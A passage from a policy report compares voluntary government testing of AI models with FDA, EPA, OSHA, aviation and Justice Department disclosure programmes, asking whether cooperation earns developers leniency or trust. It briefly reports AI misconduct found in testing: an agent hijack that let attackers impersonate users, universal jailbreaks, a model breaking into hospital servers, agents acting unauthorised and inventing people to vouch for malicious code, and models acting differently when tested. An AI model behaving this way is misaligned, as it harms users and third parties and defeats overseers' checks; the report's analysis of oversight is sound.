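uniQure applied for approval on September 2. Later that month it reported four-year results that missed the trial's main goal, and the shares fell 41% in a day, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA nevertheless accepted the application for review on November 2 and gave it priority. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, by scientists who write for families with the disease, stresses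 that acceptance only starts the review. The FDA aims to decide by May 1, 2027 and may first ask outside experts to discuss the evidence in public. uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care.

Other companies have complained of similar treatment. Biohaven said it had agreed with the FDA that evidence from outside a conventional trial could support its drug for a rare brain disease. When the FDA rejected the drug in November 2025, the company said the agency had objected to problems that such evidence always has, according to Fierce Biotech's *UniQure shares crash 40% as FDA rejects early approval path*. At a Senate hearing in February, a patient group counted 23 rejections of new treatments for rare diseases since the start of 2025, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand criticised late changes in what the FDA wanted from trials. Most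 of these accounts come from companies and their supporters, and some of the drugs may not have worked. But the complaints suggest that uniQure was not unusual in finding an informal agreement less firm than it had hoped.

### A promise not to use the data

The FDA has also tried limiting how it would use information that companies volunteered, which AI developers might want CAISI to do. In the early 2000s, drug companies were starting to study how patients' genes affected their response to drugs. Much of this work was exploratory, and nobody knew what the results meant. Companies worried that if they showed the results to the FDA, a cautious reviewer would halt a trial or demand another one because of a pattern that might be due to chance.

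In guidance from March 2005, the FDA invited companies to send in such data voluntarily and promised not to use it in decisions about approving their drugs. A separate group of scientists from several parts of the agency would look at the submissions. Companies could learn how the FDA thought about the new science, and the FDA's staff could learn it before they had to judge drugs by it. Companies made several dozen submissions over the next few years.

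The promise covered only data that companies did not have to submit. Once a company used a genetic finding to design a trial or support a claim about its drug, it had to submit the finding through the normal route, where reviewers could use it. The same applied once scientists had established that a genetic marker predicted how patients would respond. The FDA therefore gave up very little, because it agreed to ignore only evidence that nobody could yet interpret.

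This makes the programme a weaker precedent for AI than it appears. The March finding in the hospital case is easy to interpret, and a regulator would want to act on it. A closer match would be an odd result whose importance nobody yet understood, such as a model behaving differently when it seemed to detect that it was being tested. A government could promise not to act on such results with little risk to public safety, and developers might then share more of them.

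The FDA made its promise in a guidance document, so it was not legally binding. The promise also did not stop patients who sued a company from demanding the same data. Some companies might have shared their data without the promise, so its effect is hard to know.

### Rejection letters that became public

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades it treated these letters as confidential unless it later approved the drug, and often did not publish them even then. Companies could therefore choose what to tell the public. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned about 14% of the points in the letters. For 11 of the letters, the company had issued no press release.

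In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, mostly from 2020 to 2024 and for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs it had not approved, and announced that it would publish new ones soon after sending them. It removed trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

Publishing the letters lets other companies see what the FDA objects to before they make the same mistakes, and lets investors check a company's account against the agency's. But the companies whose letters were in the first batch had applied when they could expect the letters to stay private. The FDA published them years later without needing a new law, and the companies could not withdraw what they had already submitted.

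An AI developer faces the same risk. Officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so a developer tested today can expect a bad result to stay private for now. But a later administration might want the public to see what the government knew about these models. To keep the result private then, the developer would need a binding commitment in its agreement not to publish it, and that commitment would have to survive any renegotiation.

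### Where the comparison with AI testing holds

Early meetings mainly help drug makers find flaws in a trial while they can still fix them, such as too few participants or the wrong outcome measure. AI developers get the same benefit when CAISI finds a weakness before release. For both, this benefit is much more reliable than any legal protection because it doesn't depend on officials keeping their word afterwards.

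The FDA's minutes would also be worth copying. CAISI could send each developer a short record of which version of the model it tested, what it found, what it recommended and where the two sides disagreed. The record would not bind any agency, but it would prevent an argument like uniQure's about what officials had said. A developer might not want this record if the test went badly, since an opponent could obtain it in a lawsuit.

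Leadership changes are a risk under both systems. CAISI had several heads in 2026, and the FDA reversed its position on AMT-130 after its leaders left. The FDA has detailed regulations, decades of precedent and thousands of permanent staff, yet it could not give uniQure a stable answer for two years. CAISI, a small office with an acting head, would probably not do better.

### Where it breaks

The FDA both advises companies on their trials and later decides whether to approve their products. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval, and the law requires it to approve an application that meets the statutory standard. A company that persuades the FDA to accept a trial design has therefore settled part of the later decision. CAISI advises developers but approves nothing, so it makes no later decision that its advice could bind. Even if CAISI made a promise as firm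 as a special protocol assessment, enforcers could still act.

AI developers also gain from this difference. uniQure couldn't sell AMT-130 while the FDA opposed it, and the company lost most of its market value while it waited. An AI developer that disagrees with CAISI can usually release its model anyway, and few developers would give up that freedom in exchange for better meeting minutes.

Drug makers and the FDA can also agree before a trial what would count as success. They choose the patients, the measurement and the statistical test, and both say they will take the result seriously. Without a pass mark from CAISI, a developer and an evaluator can't make an equivalent agreement.

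A developer and a federal agency could agree on a set of attacks, a version of the model and a maximum success rate, and the agency could promise not to restrict a model that passed unless a substantial new issue emerged. But substantial new issues emerge constantly in AI. A change in medical opinion like the one that undid Amarin's agreement takes years and several large trials, whereas somebody can find a new way around a model's safeguards in an afternoon. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have freed the government from such a promise.

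The procedure would still have helped Anthropic. If the government had been required to give written reasons and hold a meeting before acting, as the FDA must before it withdraws an agreement, the two sides could have examined Amazon's report together while the model was still available. Officials would reply that a few days is a long time to leave a dangerous model online. The FDA's rule on advisory opinions has an exception that lets the commissioner personally act at once against an immediate danger to health, and an AI agency could have a similar one. The agency would at least have to name the official responsible for using it.

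The draft SAFE AI Act would also bring AI testing closer to the FDA model by making the Commerce Department both adviser and judge. Congress could make the department's advice binding on its later decision. Developers would have more reason to seek written agreements like those drug makers have, and being frank without one would be riskier.

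## What studies of other disclosure programmes measured

Amarin and uniQure lost heavily after relying on the FDA, but individual cases cannot show how often cooperation helps a company. No statistics exist yet on how enforcers treat AI developers whose models CAISI has tested. Studies of factories, workplaces, pilots and companies that report their own crimes have produced some statistics, of uneven quality. They suggest that those who come forward often get lighter treatment from the agency concerned, mostly through fewer routine inspections and smaller penalties for minor violations.

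### Factories that report their own violations

Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has cut penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions, including that the firm must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60, and that the violation must not have caused serious harm. A firm that meets all nine pays no punitive penalty, only the money it saved by breaking the rule. A firm that found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic audit, but meets the other eight conditions, gets 75% off the punitive penalty.

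The EPA did not promise these firms fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told the researchers Michael Toffel and Jodi Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that had reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a plant that slips up once is "probably making mistakes in other areas".

A researcher can't find out which attitude prevailed just by comparing the number of inspections at firms that disclosed and firms that didn't. Suppose there are 50 careful plants and 50 careless ones. Inspectors choose which plants to visit using only past records, and each year they visit 10% of the careful plants and 50% of the careless ones. If 40 careful plants and 10 careless ones volunteer for a disclosure programme, inspectors will visit an average of 9 of the 50 volunteers and 21 of the 50 others each year. Volunteering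 will seem to have cut inspections by more than half, even though the inspectors ignored it.

This selection problem affects every programme in which companies choose whether to take part. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (2006) compared 551 companies that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy with 551 that regulators had caught, and found that large companies were more likely to disclose. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) cites other research in which recently inspected or prosecuted plants were the most likely to disclose, though Stretesky found no evidence of that.

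The best-known attempt to get around the problem is Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They concluded that regulators shifted attention away from firms that disclosed, and that this relief was "warranted" because those firms then complied better and polluted less. An earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008), gives detailed figures for plants covered by the Clean Air Act, comparing 688 that disclosed with more than 19,000 that did not. The researchers matched each discloser with plants in the same industry that had the same number of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two years before the disclosure. They then followed both groups for up to five years and compared how much each had changed.

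Inspections fell by 17% at the plants that disclosed, relative to their matches. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, fell by 20%, or roughly one fewer release per plant every three years. Almost all of these declines occurred at plants with clean records, where inspections and releases both fell by 23%. At plants with a recent violation or enforcement action, disclosure made no detectable difference to inspections or releases.

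Matching can only adjust for what the EPA's databases record. If a plant hired a better environmental manager, who reported an old violation and also replaced some leaky tanks, the effect of replacing the tanks would look like an effect of the disclosure. The plants also reported their own release figures.

Stafford studied hazardous waste instead of air pollution and found a much larger effect. Of about 631,000 facilities, 325 disclosed a violation in 2001, and disclosing cut their chance of an inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. Facilities with poor records gained most. A typical one had a 15% chance of an inspection if it didn't disclose and almost none if it did, while a typical facility with a clean record had less than a 2% chance even without disclosing.

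The two studies therefore disagree about whether disclosure helps a firm that officials already distrust, which is what a developer in Anthropic's position would most like to know. They cover different laws and periods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Toffel and Short's result seems more dependable, because Stafford studied fewer disclosers and followed them for only a year. She also had to assume that state laws granting immunity to disclosers influenced whether firms disclosed but not how inspectors chose whom to visit.

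Stafford worried that firms could exploit this leniency by disclosing a trivial violation and then committing worse ones while inspectors stayed away. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big field, small potatoes* (2004) compared disclosed violations with those the EPA detected itself, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. According to Stafford's summary, more than 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping.

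That limits what an AI developer can learn from the Audit Policy. CAISI's March finding in the hospital case is far more alarming than a missing form, but it is not a violation, so an agency has no penalty to reduce at the time. The developer needs leniency later, after someone has been hurt, and the Audit Policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

Some states went further than the EPA and passed laws that kept firms' audits out of court or waived their penalties altogether. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes a survey which found that these laws did not affect whether firms audited themselves or disclosed violations. (Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, which was defending a rival policy.) Stafford's data suggest that the type of protection matters, because firms disclosed more often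 in states that waived penalties but not in states that only kept audits confidential. If developers behave the same way, confidentiality alone will not persuade them to tell CAISI much more than they do now.

### Rewards that officials had not promised

In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It said this "33/50" programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement and companies that refused would get no special scrutiny. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) checked whether officials followed this policy, using records on 319 companies and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995.

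By 1995, membership had lowered a plant's chance of an inspection in a given year by an estimated 26% and its chance of an enforcement action by an estimated 44%. Companies with a recent enforcement action were also more likely to join, as one would expect if they hoped for leniency. Of the studies here, this one most strongly supports the idea of an implied safe harbor, since officials apparently rewarded cooperation after saying in writing that they would not.

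The raw numbers show smaller differences. Inspectors visited 32% of members' plants in an average year before the programme and 30% afterwards, while the figure for other companies rose from 25% to 28%. Enforcement actions became more common in both groups, but the increase was smaller for members. The average number of inspections per plant increased by the same amount in both groups. The larger estimates appear only after adjusting for company size, industry, earlier violations and other differences, and the effect on enforcement was statistically clear only in 1992 and 1995. Innes and Sam tested whether hidden differences between members and non-members explained their results on inspections and enforcement, and found no evidence that they did.

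*Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) examines how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, treated members of Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by the chemical industry. OSHA made fewer planned inspections of members than of other firms, and may have been more lenient when it did inspect them. But members were no less likely to be inspected overall, because OSHA also inspects in response to events such as accidents and complaints.

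The selection problem remains here, since companies chose to join. Members' good standing seems to have influenced the planned inspections, which officials were free to make or skip, but it did not stop officials from making unplanned inspections after something had happened. Two AI cases resemble these unplanned inspections. Fable 5 was suspended after Amazon reported a bypass, and California sued OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

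### Workplaces that skip routine inspections

OSHA also runs the Voluntary Protection Programs. Worksites with low injury rates and thorough safety systems can apply to join, and OSHA exempts those it accepts from routine inspections. By 2009 the scheme covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a critical review, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). GAO examined 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The programme's files contained no record that its regional staff had responded to the deaths. GAO then read the separate inspection files and found that some sites had broken safety rules in ways related to the deaths. One had seven serious violations. Some sites that no longer qualified as exemplary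 had stayed in the programme.

GAO chose those sites because someone had died there, so we can't tell from them whether members were more dangerous than other workplaces. OSHA couldn't show that members were safer either. GAO reported that OSHA's only assessment of the programme's effect on injuries was a study it paid a consulting firm to do, which was unreliable because of its design and low response rates. OSHA promised to evaluate the programme, and in August 2009 its acting head, Jordan Barab, ordered regional offices to tighten their administration of it (*Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

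Members of this programme do receive the exemption it offers, because the exemption is written down and the agency that grants it also carries out the inspections. The risk falls on the public, because a site could keep the exemption after it stopped deserving it. The Illinois bill SB 3444 had a similar weakness, since it would have rewarded developers for signing an agreement.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

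In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report dangerous incidents, including their own errors. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

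The FAA may still learn about a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It will then record the violation but waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, from cabin crew, controllers and mechanics as well as pilots. People will evidently confess in large numbers when the promise is clear and filing a report takes little effort. But nobody can tell from the total how many of them would otherwise have faced a penalty, and there is no comparison group of similar pilots without the waiver. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by GAO that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for measuring whether the scheme worked.

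### Companies that report their own crimes

The Justice Department can offer the largest reward for disclosure. In April 2016 it started a pilot programme for companies that had bribed foreign officials, and in November 2017 it made the terms a standing policy. If a company reported the crime voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, prosecutors would presume that they should not prosecute, unless there were aggravating circumstances such as the involvement of senior executives. The company still had to hand over its profits from the crime. In May 2025 the department replaced the presumption with a commitment not to prosecute when a company met every condition and there were no aggravating circumstances.

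The department received 30 voluntary disclosures in the pilot's first 18 months, compared with 18 in the 18 months before. It declined to prosecute seven cases under the pilot, and by the end of 2024 it had published about 20 declinations in total. It says it counts a case as a declination only if it would otherwise have prosecuted or settled it, but outsiders cannot check this. They also cannot calculate a success rate, because the department does not publish the outcome for every company that came forward. Companies that face weak cases, or that can blame a few rogue employees, may be the most willing to confess.

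Disclosure can protect a company from prosecution without protecting it from shareholder lawsuits. Cognizant, an American technology-services company, told the US Justice Department about suspected bribes in India within two weeks of its board learning of them. Prosecutors declined to prosecute the company in 2019, even though senior executives had been involved. Shareholders also sued, and in 2021 Cognizant agreed to pay them $95 million.

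### Which of these conditions AI testing meets

| Programme | Written promise of lighter treatment | Who runs it | Who enforces | Evidence that cooperation paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Policy | On penalties, but not on inspections | EPA | EPA and states | Fewer inspections, though studies disagree about for whom |
| 33/50 | None | EPA | EPA and states | Fewer inspections and enforcement actions, after adjustments |
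| Responsible Care | None | Chemical industry | OSHA | Fewer planned inspections only |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | On routine inspections | OSHA | OSHA, and states with their own agencies | The exemption itself |
| Aviation safety reporting | On fines and suspensions | NASA | FAA | Many reports, but no count of penalties avoided |
| Justice Department policy | On prosecution | Justice Department | Justice Department | About 20 published declinations by the end of 2024 |
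| CAISI testing | None published | CAISI | Other federal agencies, states, the EU | No statistics |

In most of these programmes, the agency that receives the information can also reward the company for it. Aviation is an exception, where pilots report to NASA, which, like CAISI, can't punish anyone for what they report. The arrangement works for pilots because the FAA, which can punish them, has publicly promised not to. No agency that could act against an AI developer is known to have made a similar promise about CAISI's findings.

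Firms in the 33/50 programme gained from taking part, even without written terms promising a reward. But they would have had trouble noticing the benefit, since economists needed seven years of data on more than a thousand plants to detect it. A benefit that hard to detect is of little use to a developer deciding whether to hand over one particular model. With written terms, a firm can work out beforehand what it will get. The EPA now runs a web portal that processes disclosures of civil violations automatically, so a firm that meets the conditions does not need contacts at the agency.

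AI testing does involve a repeat relationship, because the leading developers bring CAISI one model after another, much as a factory deals with the same regulators year after year. Both sides therefore have a reason to behave well. Changes of leadership weaken that incentive, and so does the small number of developers, because one public quarrel can outweigh several years of good conduct.

Cooperative factories' clearest gain was fewer inspections, which AI developers also can't be offered because no American agency routinely inspects AI models. The nearest equivalent to an inspection is the review of up to 30 days under the June 2026 order. Officials could agree to finish this review sooner for a developer whose earlier submissions were complete and accurate. For a company trying to release a model before its competitors, saving two weeks might be worth more than a reduced fine.

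## Does testing make a developer more trusted

A developer can gain from testing even if officials never treat it leniently, as long as the tests make people trust it more. Developers seem to expect this, since they often mention the tests in public. But there is little evidence that the tests increase trust, and citing CAISI's tests has probably helped developers less since CAISI stopped publishing results in June 2026.

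### What developers claim

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both were frank about failures. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI's staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

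Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several universal jailbreaks that government testers found. The company restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, instead of only fixing that one vulnerability.

Both companies claimed that the tests had made their models safer, and the fixes they described support that. Neither claimed that the government had found its models safe. OpenAI also reported UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institute's own note that day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, contained no verdict on the safeguards and referred readers to the companies' posts. Two weeks later NIST did the same, adding that the posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work. Neither note therefore gives readers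 a separate account to check the companies' posts against. The testers probably agreed with the posts, since they recommended them, but they let the companies choose what to disclose.

Other statements rely more on the government's name. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft linked its new agreements with CAISI and UK AISI to "public trust and confidence" on the day it announced them, before it had any results to report. Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that such partnerships make models "more reliable and trustworthy". In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with UK AISI in a post that also called Gemini 3 its "most intelligent and secure model to date". That was Google's own judgement, but a hurried reader might attribute it to UK AISI. Earlier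 that year, critics had attacked Google for giving UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, are more careful. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported UK AISI's hacking tests beside five evaluations of its own. It concluded that the model was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) based its claims about jailbreaks on internal and external testing. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests could not establish reliability.

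According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that Astra went through the standard testing with the government, which did not ask for any changes. Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring because he doubted that the officials running the tests understood what was going on, though many people would take the lack of requested changes to mean the government approved.

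The evaluators may also have had little time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside groups that tested one developer's models, including CAISI and UK AISI. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator got before release was between two and three weeks.

### What surveys and experiments show

There seems to be no published survey or experiment on whether people trust a developer more because CAISI or UK AISI tested its model, and no published evidence on whether insurers charge such a developer less or businesses prefer to buy from it. The closest surveys are about who people think should do the testing.

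Developers certainly have trust to gain. In a 2025 Pew survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and so did 55% of AI experts. A Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe, asked who should test AI systems before release. Independent experts were the choice of 72%, the government of 48% and the companies themselves of 37%. (People could evidently choose more than one.)

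That gap is awkward for a developer hoping to benefit from CAISI's name, because many people who want independent experts do not want the government. Anthropic puts its government testers in the more popular category, calling them "independent external experts" in 2025 and listing both institutes in *Voluntary commitments* as independent organisations alongside METR. It probably means that they are independent of Anthropic, which is true.

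Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, while Anthropic's models were offline. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. A company that advertises its government tests may therefore be reaching many people who haven't followed the subject. Support for openness was much stronger, with 89% wanting companies to be required to publish their safety-test results and the same share wanting compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems.

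Partnerships may have some public appeal. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Of those who did choose an arrangement, more than half preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. But the question was about running advanced AI rather than testing it, and voluntary testing leaves the company in charge.

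People may also say they want a test without trusting a product more once it has passed. Research on product labels gives mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examined certificates for software that invests people's money. Its title suggests that verification did not change how much people said they trusted the software but may have changed how they invested. If so, surveys could miss a commercial benefit. The paper cites a 2008 study by Kim and colleagues in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because people did not understand them, and a 2024 study that found no effect from AI certification labels. A 2020 study it cites found that labels raised trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness, which suggests that testing would most help a developer with a poor reputation.

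Trust in a label also depends on who issues it. In the interviews described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people preferred labels from an unbiased third party, and some doubted labels that companies could award themselves. A company's own summary of a government test falls between these two kinds of label.

### Results that nobody can read

Microsoft compared AI testing with checking airbags, seatbelts and brakes when it announced its agreements. But American car buyers can look up the government's crash-test results. Few people can judge what a CAISI test is worth without seeing what the evaluators tried and how the model did.

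The government has given only partial reasons for its secrecy. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the halt to CAISI's publications was meant to last while the administration carried out the June order. The halt came amid worries that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Nobody has fully explained why the framework for the new review is also secret. Forlini wrote that the motive might be national security or a wish to avoid outside experts' comments.

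Secrecy is easy to defend for some of this material, because a full report on how a model broke into hospital servers would help criminals. But the government could publish a score, a list of the dangers it tested for or a general conclusion without revealing the method. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes British results for a named OpenAI model.

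Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" companies are meeting, or see who is helping to shape the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can still study what the companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's documentation was, but did not evaluate the models.

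### Who controls the tester

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November 2026, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that officials might soften or bury results to please AI companies, though nobody in the story gives an example of an altered finding. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

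The White House's explanation is administrative. According to Reuters, an official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. One of their new superiors will be Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Wall Street Journal named him among the officials who had told the center to stop publishing results, though that doesn't prove he would interfere with the results themselves.

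The center has few defences against pressure. Its duties are not written into law (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), so officials can easily reassign them. Its leadership has changed too often for any director to build much authority. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher to run the center, then replaced them with Chris Fall before they had finished joining. Fall resigned in July, and the NIST director who took over had been at NIST for about three weeks, according to Axios.

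The first choice of director also shows a problem unrelated to the White House. Many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. A director from Anthropic might have been the most capable evaluator available, but rivals would still have questioned any good result for Anthropic.

### Whether the tester can say no

A test is also more convincing if the tester can require it, which UK AISI could not do in September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government.

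Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen of the actions involved the previous model, Mythos 5. In one run, an agent wrote malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found that nobody had been harmed. The institute said the setup did not reflect commercial use, because it had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

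Anthropic has not explained why the institute tested Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. It may have been punishing the institute for publishing bad news, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations after the incident while it tightened its controls. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to selected American organisations, although the same had been true of Mythos 5. Whatever the reason, a tester that relies on invitations risks not being invited back when it publishes something embarrassing. The press coverage also suggests that skipping a test can damage a developer's reputation, at least once people expect one.

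American officials have more power in practice. They persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and in July they gave the company what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch. A refusal from them would matter, but they have published no standard, so outsiders can't tell whether they approve a model because it is safe enough or because its developer has been cooperative enough.

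### Borrowed authority and a tainted tester

One worry is that companies gain the state's authority while giving little in return. When OpenAI first offered the government early access to its models, Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government "stamp of approval would certainly help on the trust front", but warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the benefit. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI has since called for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI may sincerely want better tests, but a respected tester would also make OpenAI's good results more valuable, and federal leadership could weaken the case for stricter state laws.

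Testing could also make developers less trusted if the government doing it is politicised. Conner, in the Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagines a president holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. Conner also imagines the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. These scenarios are hypothetical, the center is a left-leaning think tank, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer could not easily disprove such suspicions, because the records that would clear it are secret. Foreign customers might be especially wary of a model that the White House had approved in private.

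The worry that developers will use the tests for publicity seems better supported for now, because they have already done so. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a test result for political reasons. That worry could become serious quickly, though, since a single leaked instruction to soften a finding would cast doubt on the center's good reports about every developer. Companies that also let UK AISI and private groups test their models would have other results to cite.

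### When a claim about testing is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A literally true statement can still mislead because of what it leaves out.

Suppose the developer in the hospital case advertises its April release as "tested by the US government". That is true, but customers may assume the model did well, when it actually broke into the servers with its safeguards off. The developer could answer that it strengthened the safeguards before release. "Approved by the US government" would be much harder to defend, because CAISI does not approve models and NIST's contracts usually forbid any hint of endorsement. Vague praise such as "trustworthy" is less risky, because courts often treat it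 as ordinary sales talk.

The FTC has already used a government test to challenge a company's advertising. IntelliVision made strong claims about the accuracy of its facial-recognition software. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the agency pointed out that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it had claimed, and had no tests to support its claim that nobody could fool the system. Under the settlement, the company may not make claims about the software's effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to back them. FTC commissioners approved the final order 5–0.

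NIST publishes its rankings of facial-recognition software, so anyone could have checked IntelliVision's claims. Customers and competitors cannot check a developer's account of a secret CAISI test, so exaggeration is harder to catch. The FTC could still demand the developer's copy of the report, and might get CAISI's copy too.

Customers can sue under state consumer laws, but they generally have to show that the claim caused them a loss. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who said they had bought locks because of false "Made in U.S.A." labels. Someone who paid for a model because of its government testing could make a similar argument, and the developer might cite the studies in which labels had no effect. The hospital bought nothing from the developer, so it would have trouble using these laws.

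A developer can avoid most of this risk by stating which version the evaluators tested, for which dangers, and with which safeguards switched on. It should also say that the evaluators did not approve the release, even if that makes its advertising less impressive.

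## When cooperation pays a developer

When a developer decides whether to let CAISI test a model, no one yet knows what the test will find, who might sue, or whether customers will care. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly those made by polluters and makers of consumer products.

### A lower penalty for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large a discount an enforcer should offer people who report their own offences. Suppose an agency catches a fifth of polluters and fines each of them $50 million. A polluter that keeps quiet will pay $10 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is $10 million or less. At exactly $10 million, polluting costs a firm the same on average as it would without the discount, so the discount doesn't encourage pollution. The agency no longer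 has to investigate the firms that confess, and firms that dislike risk are better off paying a known $10 million than risking a $50 million fine.

The discount in this example is 80%, and it would have to be larger if the agency caught fewer polluters. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small, even where offenders had a good chance of escaping punishment.

Their model has a single enforcer that sets both the fine and the discount. AI developers face several enforcers, as well as anyone their models injure. Even if the Federal Trade Commission waived its fine for developers that came forward, a developer might keep quiet because its disclosures could help the hospital's lawyers.

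Another assumption of the model is that offenders know what they have done. Before the March test in the hospital case, the developer may not know that its AI model can break into the servers, and it has to decide whether to find out.

### Tests that help the other side

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines that decision. It begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, which the state health department would never have known about without the review, and the department sought more than $1 million in fines.

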